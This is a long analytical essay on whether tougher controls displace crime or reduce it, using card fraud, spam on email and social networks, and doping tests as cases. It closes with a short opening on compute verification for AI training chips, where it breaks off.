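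The liability shift changed who bore the cost of fraud without necessarily reducing it. In 2021, merchants on dual-message networks lost 7.9 basis points to card-present fraud and issuers lost 4.3. An issuer tracking only its own losses would have seen an improvement since 2015, even though the combined loss rate for all parties had risen.

### What later lowered online fraud

Defenders eventually found ways to protect online payments without reading a chip. In 2020, the European Union began requiring strong customer authentication. Customers must confirm a payment with two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to their phone, unless an exemption applies. Many merchants meet this requirement through 3-D Secure, a protocol that passes the shopper to the card issuer for the check. If the check succeeds, liability for fraud generally passes from the merchant to the issuer,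 which gives merchants a reason to use the protocol.

Tokenisation replaces the card number with a substitute that works only in a limited setting, such as one shop or one phone, so data stolen from a shop is of little use elsewhere. Risk scoring uses statistical models to compare each payment with past fraud and with the customer's usual behaviour. The issuer can then refuse a suspicious payment or ask for more proof of identity.

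In France, banks had given 98 percent of cardholders a means of strong authentication by 2017, 73 percent of merchants supported 3-D Secure, and the protocol covered 41 percent of card-not-present payments. The card-not-present fraud rate fell sharply in both 2016 and 2017, but the defences arrived together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Australia introduced an industry framework against card-not-present fraud in 2019. AusPayNet's *Fraud Report 2023* (2023) shows that the overall fraud rate fell from 7.3 basis points in 2018 to 5.7 in 2019 and stayed near that level until 2022. It then rose to 7.9 in 2024, mostly because of fraud at foreign merchants. According to AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan*, which covers 2024, the rate on domestic card-not-present payments fell to a record low of 9.7 basis points, while the rate on overseas payments was more than 12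 times as high. Overseas card use made up 3 percent of spending, but overseas card-not-present fraud made up half of all card fraud. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jul 24* recorded an 11.1 percent fall in domestic card-not-present fraud in the year to June 2025 and almost no change overseas.

Fraud at foreign merchants may have grown because the framework pushed fraudsters there, or for other reasons. European figures also suggest that cross-border payments are more vulnerable. Card fraud was 17 times higher in cross-border cases, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? reports that foreign payment firms processed 75 percent of card-not-present fraud linked to online sales in 2024.

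British card-not-present losses fell from £506.4 million in 2018 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. UK Finance attributes part of the recent growth to criminals who trick customers into revealing their one-time passcodes. This is adaptation rather than displacement, because the fraudster still has to get past the passcode check. The average loss per case fell from about £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.44 million to 3.20 million. Total losses were therefore slightly lower in 2025 than in 2016, even before adjusting for inflation.

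### Whether fraud moved to authorised scams

In authorised push payment fraud, the fraudster deceives the victim into sending the money, for example by posing as a bank, a seller or a romantic partner. Authentication alone cannot block the payment, because the genuine customer is making it and passes every check.

British losses to authorised scams rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud, including card and remote banking fraud, fell by 5 percent, to £703.4 million. According to The Paypers' *UK Finance*, a news summary of the trade body's report on the first half of 2026, losses to authorised scams rose by 22 percent from a year earlier, to £316 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2 percent, to £343.5 million. Losses from remote card purchases fell by 10 percent. UK Finance says better authentication and detection are pushing criminals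 towards scams.

Displacement probably does not explain most of this growth. Unauthorised losses fell by about £7 million in the first half of 2026, while scam losses rose by about £57 million. Scams may have been more lucrative for offenders who left card fraud, but to account for the whole rise they would have had to earn about eight times what they gave up. The two kinds of fraud have also moved in the same direction, with both falling between 2021 and 2023 and rising in 2024. Some scams recorded in 2025 had begun years earlier, because victims of false investments are often slow to realise what has happened.

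A fall in losses can understate how much fraud a defence has prevented, because losses might otherwise have risen. Yet there is little sign that fraudsters have abandoned cards. British banks say they stopped £1.33 billion of card fraud in 2025, and another £595 million succeeded, which puts attempts at about £1.93 billion, up from £1.78 billion in 2024.

The mix of scams also changed. Banks can now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account receiving the money. This helps when a fraudster has diverted a payment meant for someone else, but not when the customer has chosen to pay the fraudster, for example for a fictitious investment. Diversion scams fell from over half of authorised losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. But between 2024 and 2025, losses to diversion scams fell by only about £21 million, while losses to scams in which the victim meant to pay the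 fraudster rose by £113 million. Here too, the growth was too large to be explained only by offenders replacing what they had lost. Much of this fraud begins on online platforms that banks do not control.

Even partial displacement from card fraud to scams could increase total harm. The average British authorised scam cost about £2,300 in 2025, compared with £158 for the average card fraud. Banks refund almost all card fraud losses, but victims of authorised scams recovered only 61 percent of theirs.

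A joint report by the European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Banking Authority (2025) found that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, while its share of all payments stayed at about 0.002 percent. Strong authentication remained effective against the fraud it was designed to stop, but fraudsters were increasingly manipulating payers. The ECB puts card fraud at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033 percent of card spending. Legal summaries of the report give different figures for fraudulent credit transfers, which include many scams in which the payer authorised the transfer. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €2.2 billion, and Mondaq's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives €2.5 billion.

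The report also describes fraudsters targeting payments exempt from authentication, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*. More recent figures suggest that the average fraud is getting larger. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments in the euro area was stable in the year to the first half of 2025, while their value rose by 6 percent. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the value of payment fraud in Ireland rose by 27 percent in 2025, with only marginally more cases. A move towards authorised scams would produce larger frauds, but these totals do not establish that card fraudsters made the move.

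### How much of the textbook case survives

Chips nearly eliminated counterfeit fraud where almost every terminal required them. This part of the textbook account is well supported. Evidence from the United States supports it indirectly, because magnetic stripes still worked there and counterfeit fraud persisted on the largest networks.

Fraudsters probably did move online, since card-not-present fraud rates rose after chip adoption in many countries during the 2000s. But the size of the shift is usually exaggerated. Early Australian figures from Finextra imply that skimming fraud was worth about A$45 million a year before it began to fall. If all of it had moved online, it would have made up less than a tenth of the A$476 million that Australia lost to card-not-present fraud in 2017. The shift could have contributed more than this, because skimming might have grown considerably without the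 chip. Still, most online fraud must have come from the growth of online shopping and its weak protection.

No country offers a clean test of displacement, because each adopted chips while its customers were moving online and none kept a comparable group of cards without chips. Researchers can show that figures for money lost overstate displacement, but they cannot say what share of counterfeit fraud moved to other channels. The British fraud rate has still fallen since 2010, which would be hard to explain if fraudsters had been able to replace everything they lost. Australia's rate fell in 2019, held steady until 2022 and then rose again along with fraud at foreign merchants, which its domestic defences did not cover.

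## Spam beyond email

Email providers hardened their channel by filtering out spam (unsolicited bulk messages), much as banks hardened cards. Scams later spread through social networks, text messages and messaging apps, which is consistent with spammers having moved there. This is harder to check than the shift in card fraud, because a bank sees fraud on its own cards both in shops and online, but an email provider does not see what the same spammer posts elsewhere.

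### What a filter does to a spammer's income

For each message sent, a spammer with something to sell can expect to earn

share delivered × share clicked × share of visitors who buy × profit per sale − cost of sending

Sending spam costs almost nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even if hardly anyone responds. If a filter improves from blocking 98 percent of messages to blocking 99 percent, it halves the share delivered, and so halves the spammer's revenue. The spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many messages, provided each still earns more than it costs. Better filtering can therefore lead spammers to send more, until a message no longer covers its cost and the campaign stops.

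In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to harmless copies of the advertised sites. Storm sent advertisements for an online pharmacy to about 348 million addresses, and mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them. The messages brought 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost heavily. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves, and thought that such thin margins would make spammers vulnerable to new defences.

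The filters varied widely in effectiveness. In the researchers' test accounts, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages reached an inbox at Gmail or Yahoo, and none did at Hotmail. But many less prominent mail domains seemed to have no effective protection, so a spammer could still reach readers without leaving email.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. According to Pearson's summary of their article, *The economics of spam*, they estimated that about 1.8 percent of spam reached its intended recipient.

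### Twitter in 2010

*@spam* (Grier, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) is an early measurement of spam on a social network. It describes Twitter as it was sixteen years ago, but it shows what a lightly defended channel offered spammers when email filters were already good.

Over one month in January and February 2010, the researchers collected more than 200 million tweets and followed 25 million different links to their final pages. They repeatedly checked those pages against three blacklists of known harmful or spam-advertised sites. About 8 percent of the links led to a listed site, and about 95 percent of those were scams. The rest led to malicious software or to phishing pages, which trick people into giving up passwords. When the researchers opened a random sample of links themselves, they judged 26 percent to be spam, so the blacklists were missing most of it.

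The researchers counted clicks on 245,000 of the spam links using statistics from the link-shortening service bit.ly. Almost 98 percent of these links received no clicks, while the rest drew over 1.6 million. The researchers then divided each link's clicks by its reach, defined as the number of tweets carrying it multiplied by the followers who could have seen each one. The average rate on Twitter was 0.13 percent, at least 20 times the 0.003 to 0.006 percent they cited for email from the Storm experiment.

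This comparison exaggerates the difference in how readers behaved. The email rates count every address Storm tried, including the roughly three-quarters whose mail servers refused the message. Counting only accepted messages raises the email rates to between 0.013 and 0.027 percent, and Twitter's advantage shrinks to a factor of five to ten. Filters then diverted many of the accepted messages into junk folders. If only 1.8 percent of Storm's messages reached a reader, as Rao and Reiley estimated for spam in general, the email rates rise to between 0.17 and 0.38 percent, higher than Twitter's.

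That last step combines two separate estimates, and many followers counted in a tweet's reach never saw the tweet. Still, it suggests that Twitter attracted spammers mainly because their messages got through, not because its users were much easier to fool. In *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse*, Thomas (2013) also calls the 0.13 percent a rough estimate. The bit.ly statistics covered each link's whole history, but the researchers observed tweets for only a month, so they may have underestimated reach and overstated the rate.

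Paying to reach Twitter users could be worthwhile even though it cost more per message than email. One service that some spammers used charged $5 to repeat a message to 2,500 Twitter followers, or $2 per thousand, about 25 times the price of email spam. If those followers clicked at the average rate, each click cost about $1.50. At the pharmacy campaign's click rate, a click through email cost about $2.60.

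Most of the spam came from accounts that had probably belonged to ordinary users. Grier and colleagues checked 43,000 accounts that had posted at least one blacklisted link and found signs of automation, such as posting at fixed intervals or repeating the same text, in only about 16 percent. Most of the others had posted just a couple of spam links among normal tweets. The researchers concluded that spammers had stolen these accounts, which came with followers who trusted their owners.

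Twitter blocked links to malicious software at that time but had no filter for other spam, and the available blacklists were too slow to make up for this. Thomas reports that most spam appeared 4 to 20 days before a blacklist flagged its link, while over 90 percent of visits came within two days of posting. Email defenders had faster tools, including a blacklist of spam-sending machines. Of the Storm computers it would ever catch, it had already listed most by the time they received instructions to send spam, and it typically listed the others within an hour and a half.

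Trend Micro's *An In-Depth Analysis of Abuse on Twitter* disputes the view that blacklists work poorly. It examined 500 million tweets from a two-week period and estimates that about 5 percent of tweets with links were malicious or spam. Trend Micro sells security products, so its estimates deserve more caution than the academic ones.

### Whether the same spammers moved

If email spammers had moved to Twitter, some of their websites and servers might have turned up there too. Thomas tested this using filters trained on examples to recognise spam from features of each link, such as its web address, the servers behind it and the content of the page.

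| Examples used to train the filter | Email spam missed | Twitter spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 4.5% | 98.9% |
| Twitter spam | 88.1% | 22.3% |

Thomas found that a filter trained on email spam was nearly useless against Twitter spam, and vice versa. Ninety percent of the features appeared in only one of the two, and he concluded that email spammers and Twitter spammers were entirely separate people.

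The result counts against large-scale displacement, but the conclusion drawn from it goes further than the evidence. A spammer moving from email to Twitter would have had reasons to change tools, so the same person could have left different traces in each place. On Twitter, 41 percent of spam used bit.ly links, compared with 1 percent in email. Email spammers also changed their web addresses often to stay ahead of blacklists, which Twitter spammers did not yet need to do.

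Spammers had not abandoned email either. According to Pearson's summary of an article Rao and Reiley published two years after the Twitter study, 88 percent of the world's email traffic was spam. More than a decade later, in 2023 and 2024, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported that email was still the most common way fraudsters contacted the Americans who filed reports with it.

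Email filtering could have encouraged spam on social networks even if no established spammer moved there. A new spammer in 2010 would have found email crowded and well defended, and Twitter open. Social network users would still have received the extra spam, though this would not be displacement in the strict sense.

### How fraud reached Americans in 2025

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in about 3 million reports, according to Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026), which covers the FTC's March 2026 testimony to Congress. These reports cover all kinds of fraud, much of which did not begin with a bulk message.

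Text messages were the most common contact method in fraud reports, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. But among people who lost money and said how the fraudster reached them, text accounted for only 7 percent, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Websites and apps accounted for 31 percent, social media for 28, phone calls for 11 and email for 10. A likely explanation is that fraudsters can text huge numbers of people cheaply, and most people who report a text have recognised the scam.

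By money lost, social media came first, with $2.1 billion. Losses on Facebook alone were far higher than losses to text scams or to email scams. The annual figures for social media show rapid growth that has since slowed:

| Year | Reported losses to scams that began on social media |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $261 million |
| 2021 | $789 million |
| 2022 | $1.2 billion |
| 2023 | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion |
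| 2025 | $2.1 billion |

The eightfold rise does not establish that fraud moved to social media from elsewhere. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* implies a total of about $3.2 billion in 2020. Subtracting social media from both years leaves about $2.9 billion in 2020 and $13.8 billion in 2025, so all other reported losses grew nearly fivefold. This remainder includes reports that named no contact method, some of which probably involved social media. Losses attributed to social media account for less than $2 billion of the total's increase of well over $12 billion.

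Losses also depend on the type of fraud. Investment scams accounted for about half of all reported losses in 2025, and for $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion lost through social media. A channel that carries few scam messages can still have the highest reported losses if a few victims each lose their savings.

The FTC did not collect reports during the 2025 government shutdown, so that year's totals are somewhat low. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The comparison between channels is distorted if victims of text scams and victims of social media scams complain at different rates.

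A smaller source also records a shift towards online platforms. In *New Report*, the National Consumers League, an American advocacy group, says that internet platforms other than email overtook phone calls in 2025 as the most common means of first contact, with 48 percent of complaints against 26 percent for calls. The group analysed 1,376 complaints, which people chose to submit and which do not represent fraud victims in general (*Top Scams of 2025*, 2026).

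### What would separate movement from growth

Complaints count only the scams that got past filters and that someone reported. If email complaints fell, spammers might have moved to other channels, or they might be sending as much as ever while filters caught more. Email providers could tell which had happened by counting the messages they block, since total attempts would also fall if spammers had moved.

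As with card fraud, researchers would also need rates, calculated as attempts divided by the use of each channel. The best test would follow identifiable spammers before and after a change whose date is known. If one large email provider tightened its filter, researchers could check whether groups that had targeted its customers increased their posting on social networks more than groups that had targeted other providers. Affiliate accounts, through which merchants pay spammers a commission on each sale, would identify a group more reliably than web addresses, because the spammer has to be able to collect the money.

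The published figures above do not allow this test. They are more consistent with spam growing on social networks alongside email than with spammers leaving email, since email was still full of spam after social networks had become popular, and Thomas found little in common between email spam and social network spam. Some spammers may have moved anyway, and a few skilled groups could matter out of proportion to their number.

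### Why new channels attract abuse

In 2010, Twitter offered spammers a large audience, weak filtering, and stolen accounts that followers trusted. Social platforms still offer fraudsters much of this. The FTC describes scammers who hack an account to target its owner's friends, or who study a person's posts to tailor their approach. Scammers can also buy advertisements and choose an audience by age, interests or shopping habits. More than 40 percent of people who lost money to a social media scam said it began when they ordered something they had seen advertised. Platforms may have less reason to block suspicious advertisers than email providers have to block spammers, because platforms earn money from the advertisements and email providers earn nothing from spam.

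Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2006), in *Using Uncensored Communication Channels to Divert Spam Traffic*, proposed diverting spam to an open, unfiltered channel. They argued that most spam is advertising and should respond to supply and demand, and in their economic model the open channel draws spam away from ordinary email. This might work for sellers whose customers want the product. It would do little about fraudsters, because fraud depends on victims who are not expecting an advertisement, let alone a scam.

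A single scam often crosses several companies' systems. In the investment frauds the FTC describes, an advertisement or post on a social network may lead to a WhatsApp group full of invented success stories, then to a fake trading site, and then to a payment. The social network sees the advertisement and the bank sees the payment, but neither sees the whole fraud unless they share information. Banks are in an especially weak position when the customer authorises the payment.

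Thomas's results suggest that sharing filters would not be enough, because a filter trained on one service's spam fails on another's. Companies would gain more from sharing details that stay the same across channels, such as the sites where victims end up and the accounts that receive their money. Thomas recommends concentrating on the trade in fake accounts and on affiliate programmes, because many kinds of abuse depend on them. Payment can be a similar bottleneck, since a handful of banks once handled payments for 95 percent of the drugs, replica goods and software sold through spam. If a bank refuses such a merchant, it cuts off the merchant's income whether customers arrive by email or through a social network. Changing channels therefore does not help the spammer, and the merchant has to find another way to be paid.

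## Doping after new tests

An anti-doping laboratory has an advantage over an email provider because it receives the same urine or blood whichever banned method the athlete has used. But it can find only what it has a test for, and athletes have often had another method available when a new test was introduced. The clearest record is of blood doping, which raises the number of red blood cells so that the blood carries more oxygen to the muscles. It mostly helps in endurance sports such as cycling, distance running and cross-country skiing.

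### From transfusions to EPO and back

Athletes began transfusing other people's blood in the 1970s. In the 1980s drug companies began selling synthetic erythropoietin (EPO), a copy of the hormone that makes the body produce red cells, for patients with anaemia. According to *Gel card kit to detect recent homologous blood transfusion for anti-doping purpose*, a 2025 laboratory paper, transfusions then appear to have declined among athletes because EPO was potent, easy to get and simpler to use. This first switch was not displacement, because laboratories could detect neither method.

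Through the 1990s there was still no direct test for EPO. Skiing authorities set limits on haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, which at least restricted how far athletes could go. The sports physician Sergei Iljukov recalls this in *Näin veritankkaajat hyödyntävät yhtä ikiaikaista porsaanreikää*, a 2020 article in the Finnish newspaper Ilta-Sanomat. Testing for EPO itself began in 2000, the year of the Sydney Olympics, according to *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (2019). The urine test separates EPO molecules by electric charge, which works because the drug and the natural hormone carry slightly different sugars.

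Transfusions became attractive again, and by 2004 laboratories could also detect transfusions of another person's blood. Red cells carry many minor blood-group markers besides A, B and Rh, and a donor rarely matches the recipient on all of them. The laboratory stains the cells with antibodies and counts them as they pass through a laser beam. If some cells carry a marker that the rest lack, the athlete has probably received someone else's blood. The American cyclist Tyler Hamilton, an early case, challenged the test at the Court of Arbitration for Sport and lost.

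That left transfusions of the athlete's own blood, which a helper draws, stores and later returns. The returned cells carry no foreign marker, so a test has to look for subtler signs, such as changes that red cells undergo in storage. In 2020 Ilta-Sanomat reported that a Swedish company had spent 14 years on such a test. Laboratories in Oslo, Stockholm and Paris were evaluating it for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the anti-doping rules for most international sport, and its developer hoped it would be in use the following year.

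WADA does not seem to have adopted it. *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection* (August 2025) reports that officials can detect transfusions of an athlete's own blood only indirectly. *Impact of autologous blood transfusions on surface marker and microRNA profiles* (November 2025) says that proving the practice in doping cases has so far been "virtually impossible". A validated direct test therefore does not appear to exist as of 2026. Officials rely instead on long-term profiles of each athlete's blood, which led to a three-year ban for the runner Jonah Koech in 2026 (Pulse Sports, *Kenyan-Born American Runner Banned for 3 Years Over Blood Doping Violation*, 2026).

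### How well the evidence supports each move

The usual account is that the EPO test drove athletes back to transfusing other people's blood, and that a test for those transfusions then drove them to use their own. Much of this account comes from the introductions to laboratory papers. *Gel card kit* says only that the two tests "likely" led athletes to use their own blood. *Detection of Homologous Blood Transfusion in Sport Doping by Flow Cytofluorimetry* (2022) links the return to transfusions to the EPO test. Both papers are about detection methods and give the history as background, without measuring how many athletes switched.

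In 2006, *Blood doping by cobalt. Should we measure cobalt in athletes?* warned that EPO tests might prompt some athletes to try "original and unpredictable" methods. WADA now bans cobalt and the gas xenon by name because both can activate the body's own EPO production. The bans show that regulators took these methods seriously, but they don't establish that many athletes used them.

Individual cases are better evidence of motive. Hamilton later testified that he, Lance Armstrong and another team-mate had blood drawn in 2000 for use in that year's Tour de France, when an EPO test was approaching. If that is true, some riders switched directly from EPO to their own blood, years before donor blood could be detected. The order in the usual account matches when the tests arrived better than it matches what athletes did.

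Police have also found direct evidence of transfusions. In 2006 Spanish police raided the Madrid premises of the sports doctor Eufemiano Fuentes and seized around 200 bags of blood and plasma. At the 2019 world skiing championships, Austrian police caught two of the host country's skiers in the act, according to Ilta-Sanomat. These inquiries prove that athletes were using transfusions after the EPO test arrived, but not how common the practice was, since the police looked only where they already had suspicions. They also provide little evidence of what the athletes would have done without the test.

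Blood data from large groups of athletes would better show how common blood doping is, but they would be less useful for tracing a switch between methods. In Koech's case, the experts found values consistent with a prohibited substance or method, which leaves open whether he used EPO or a transfusion. A falling number of abnormal profiles would suggest less blood doping overall, but the number could stay steady even if athletes switched completely from one method to the other.

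Some athletes did not switch methods. *Sensitivity and specificity* takes WADA's testing figures for 2012 to 2017 as a sign that athletes were still using EPO more than a decade after the test appeared. They may have accepted the risk of a positive test, not known about the alternatives, or been unable to arrange them. Transfusing one's own blood requires helpers, equipment and cold storage, so it was probably open mainly to athletes with money and an organised team. This fits the earlier finding that better-resourced offenders switch more readily. There is good evidence that some elite endurance athletes switched methods because of tests, but nobody knows what share of them did.

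### THG and CERA

Laboratories traditionally tested for steroids by comparing what they found in urine with the chemical signatures of known steroids. In 2002 Don Catlin and colleagues identified norbolethone in an athlete's sample. No company had ever sold the drug, but one had tested it on patients in the 1960s, and its signature remained from those trials.

Laboratories had no signature on record for tetrahydrogestrinone (THG). Chemists had made it by modifying an existing synthetic hormone, and users called it "The Clear". Laboratories learned of it in 2003, after an informant gave American officials a sample. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays as a Detection Method for Designer Androgens* (2013) notes that chemists have made such steroids specifically to escape standard screening and could produce an almost limitless number.

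THG is better classed as displacement to an unmonitored drug than as adaptation. Its users still gave urine to the same laboratories, but those laboratories were searching for a list of known steroids that did not include THG. The evidence of motive is unusually strong, because THG had no medical market and its makers had little reason to produce it except to give athletes a steroid that laboratories would miss.

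The motive is less clear with CERA, a form of EPO with a long chemical chain that makes it last longer in the body. It went on sale in Europe in 2007 as a treatment for anaemia. Little of it passes into urine, so the existing urine test for EPO was poorly suited to it, and laboratories developed a blood test. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) then retested samples from the 2008 Beijing Games. Its *Anti-doping rule violations during or after the Games* (2019) lists five athletes whom the IOC sanctioned in November 2009, including Rashid Ramzi of Bahrain, who lost a gold medal in athletics. The list does not name the drug, but press reports at the time identified it as CERA.

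Some of these athletes may have chosen CERA because they thought laboratories could not detect it, and others because it was newer and needed fewer injections. The five cases are consistent with displacement, but they would look much the same if athletes had been taking up new drugs as they became available, as they did with EPO.

### Clauses that cover unknown drugs

Rule-makers have tried to deal with this by banning drugs that nobody has identified yet. WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025) names THG and CERA among other substances, but also contains general clauses. Section S0 bans any pharmacological substance that the other sections do not address and that no government health authority currently approves for treating people. This includes drugs still in trials, drugs that companies have abandoned, veterinary drugs and designer drugs.

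An approved medicine falls outside S0, but several other sections also cover substances with a "similar chemical structure or similar biological effect(s)" to those they name. Under the steroid clause, for example, a chemist cannot avoid the ban just by changing a molecule until its structure no longer resembles a banned steroid. The molecule must also lose the similar biological effect, which is the reason athletes want it.

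A gap remains for government-approved medicines that work in a new way, because WADA has to add each one to the Prohibited List before it is banned. Athletics Integrity Unit's *Understand the Prohibited List* explains that a drug must meet two of three criteria to be added: it can improve performance, it may harm health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. WADA also monitors some permitted substances for signs of misuse, including caffeine and markers of the weight-loss drug semaglutide in 2026.

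A general clause makes a new drug illegal but does not help anyone detect it, so it does not deter an athlete who is certain of not being caught. Its practical use comes after a laboratory has found the drug, when the athlete can no longer argue that the rules did not mention it.

Researchers have worked on a laboratory equivalent of the effect clause, called a bioassay. It exposes living cells to a sample and measures whether they respond as they would to a male hormone, whatever the chemical structure of the substance. *In Vitro Androgen Bioassays* reports that a yeast-cell test confirmed that THG was a potent steroid. Researchers later combined a bioassay with chemical analysis to detect THG in human urine. A bioassay cannot detect transfusions of an athlete's own blood, which contains no foreign substance to trigger a response.

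### Keeping samples for later tests

When laboratories develop a better test, officials can apply it to samples stored years earlier, so an athlete who evaded detection at the time may still lose a medal. The rules allowed eight years for retesting after the 2008 and 2012 Olympics, and they allow ten for samples from 2015 onwards.

The numbers come from the IOC's list of violations, IOC (2017), and the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). The agency has run the retesting programme since 2018.

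| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Violations the IOC found during the Games | 7 | 9 |
| Samples retested | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |

Retesting found about nine times as many violations as testing during the Beijing Games and eight times as many as testing during the London Games. The IOC withdrew 31 medals after the London retests. Weightlifting and athletics accounted for 64 of the 73 cases.

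About 6 percent of the retested Beijing samples and 3 percent of the London ones led to a violation. Officials chose the samples by risk, using intelligence and the record of particular sports and countries, so these rates are not estimates of how many athletes doped. For London, the first 500 or so retests produced 48 violations, according to the IOC's *The International Olympic Committee reanalyses further London 2012 samples for banned substances*. The remaining 2,200 therefore produced 25, or just over 1 percent, which suggests that officials retested the most suspicious samples first.

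For an athlete, retesting adds a second risk to the risk of being caught at the Games. If p is the chance of detection at the Games, s the chance that officials later retest the sample, and d the chance that the newer test finds the drug, then

total chance of detection = p + (1 − p) × s × d

Officials retested about 22 percent of the Beijing samples and 55 percent of the London ones. If the original test had a 10 percent chance of catching a doped athlete, and a retest had a 50 percent chance of catching one the original test missed, the total chance of being caught would be about 20 percent for Beijing and 35 percent for London. These two detection rates are illustrative. An athlete in a suspect sport would have faced a higher risk, because officials were more likely to retest that athlete's sample.

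Uncertainty is part of the deterrent. An athlete choosing a drug in 2012 had to guess what laboratories would be able to detect in 2020. The IOC also keeps its exact testing plan secret because it holds that unpredictable testing deters better. Delay weakens the deterrent. The IOC dealt with 60 of the 65 Beijing cases in its 2016 retests, and by then an athlete might have retired after years of prize money and sponsorship.

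Each stored sample also contains a limited amount of urine, so the IOC prefers to wait for a new test before opening one, unless intelligence about a particular group justifies acting sooner. In 2017 it hoped to get new tests for EPO-type drugs, blood transfusions and small peptides. When the London programme ended, most of the cases were still for steroids, which laboratories had found with a test for breakdown products that remain in the body longer than those they could look for in 2012.

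Those athletes had probably taken steroids early enough for the 2012 tests to miss them, rather than switching to an exotic drug. This is displacement to another time. Retesting worked against it but could do little about transfusions of an athlete's own blood, because no direct test for them became available before the deadline.

The general clauses and stored samples support each other. The London programme aimed to test for everything prohibited in 2012, so a drug that nobody had heard of then could count as a violation only if the general wording of the 2012 rules already covered it.

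### Banning the method

WADA also bans methods, whatever substance they involve. Its rules forbid returning any quantity of blood to the circulation, artificially improving the uptake or delivery of oxygen, and altering gene expression in any way that could improve performance. Inhaled supplemental oxygen is exempt.

The 2026 List goes further by banning any drawing of an athlete's blood except for tests or for donation at an accredited centre. According to the Athletics Integrity Unit, this reflects the fact that manipulation begins when the blood leaves the body. Investigators who find a bag of an athlete's blood may no longer need to prove that anyone planned to return it to the athlete's body. The broad rule also covers harmless practices. TASS's *Без угарного газа и пиявок. Вступил в силу новый запрещенный список WADA* (2026) points out that treatment with leeches is now banned.

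The other new rule concerns carbon monoxide. The gas displaces oxygen in the blood, and inhaling it repeatedly may stimulate the body to make more red cells. Doctors and sports scientists also use small amounts to measure an athlete's haemoglobin. During the 2024 Tour de France, the website Escape Collective reported that three professional teams used carbon monoxide rebreathing equipment. Cycling's governing body banned its use outside medical facilities in February 2025, and WADA's wider ban took effect on 1 January 2026.

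The rule forbids using rebreathing equipment to deliver the gas, except as a diagnostic procedure supervised by a medical or scientific professional. Cyclingnews' *WADA moves to ban carbon monoxide rebreathers as a performance-enhancing method* explains that top teams' diagnostic use remains legal. Enforcement may be difficult because the same equipment serves both purposes, so an inspector would have to establish why a team was using it. Cycling's governing body acted about seven months after the press report, and WADA's ban took effect about a year and a half after it, both without waiting for positive tests. There is no evidence that the teams had taken up the gas because other methods had become risky, so these measures closed a possible channel without proof that displacement had occurred.

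### Whether displaced doping gave smaller benefits

Designer steroids do not seem to have been weaker than the ones they replaced. THG was potent in laboratory tests, although no trial compared its effect on athletes with that of older drugs. There is also no obvious reason to expect a smaller benefit from CERA than from ordinary EPO, since both act on the same receptor. But THG users risked their health. *Medicinal Use of Testosterone and Related Steroids Revisited* (2021) lists infertility, serious complications from weight loss and possible suppression of the immune system among the drug's effects.

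The effect of blood doping on performance is harder to judge. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review, reports that EPO can raise maximum oxygen uptake and some other performance measures. *Sensitivity and specificity* accepts the effect on maximal performance but finds no clear proof that EPO improves actual endurance performance. *Untargeted Metabolomics Identifies a Novel Panel of Markers for Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2022) reports that early reviews of transfusions disagreed, but later evidence increasingly points to better endurance. Trials usually compare one method with no doping, so they do not show how much performance an athlete lost by switching from EPO to transfusions.

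Many athletes gave up transfusions for EPO when laboratories could detect neither, which suggests that EPO was better overall. Those who went back to transfusions because of the EPO test were therefore probably worse off, though some of that loss was in convenience and cost rather than performance. Own-blood transfusion requires planning, refrigeration and people who know about it, and *Impact of autologous blood transfusions* notes that clear convictions have often depended mainly on whistleblowers. *Age-Markers on the Red Blood Cell Surface and Erythrocyte Microparticles* (2023) adds that the practice carries risks of heart complications and, if the blood is badly stored, infection.

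Athletes may also have to use smaller doses. Iljukov told the newspaper Ilta-Sanomat that the doses of the 1990s were no longer possible, because blood profiles now flag all but very small amounts, and that a microdose brings only a "micro-benefit". This is one expert's opinion, and even a small gain can decide an elite race. If he is right, the control that most reduced blood dopers' gains was one that limits every method of adding red cells, whether or not laboratories can identify the method.

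## What compute verification would watch, and where it stops

Compute verification, like blood profiling, relies on something that different evasion channels have in common, because training a very large AI model takes many AI chips. It would work only if inspectors could account for nearly all of those chips.

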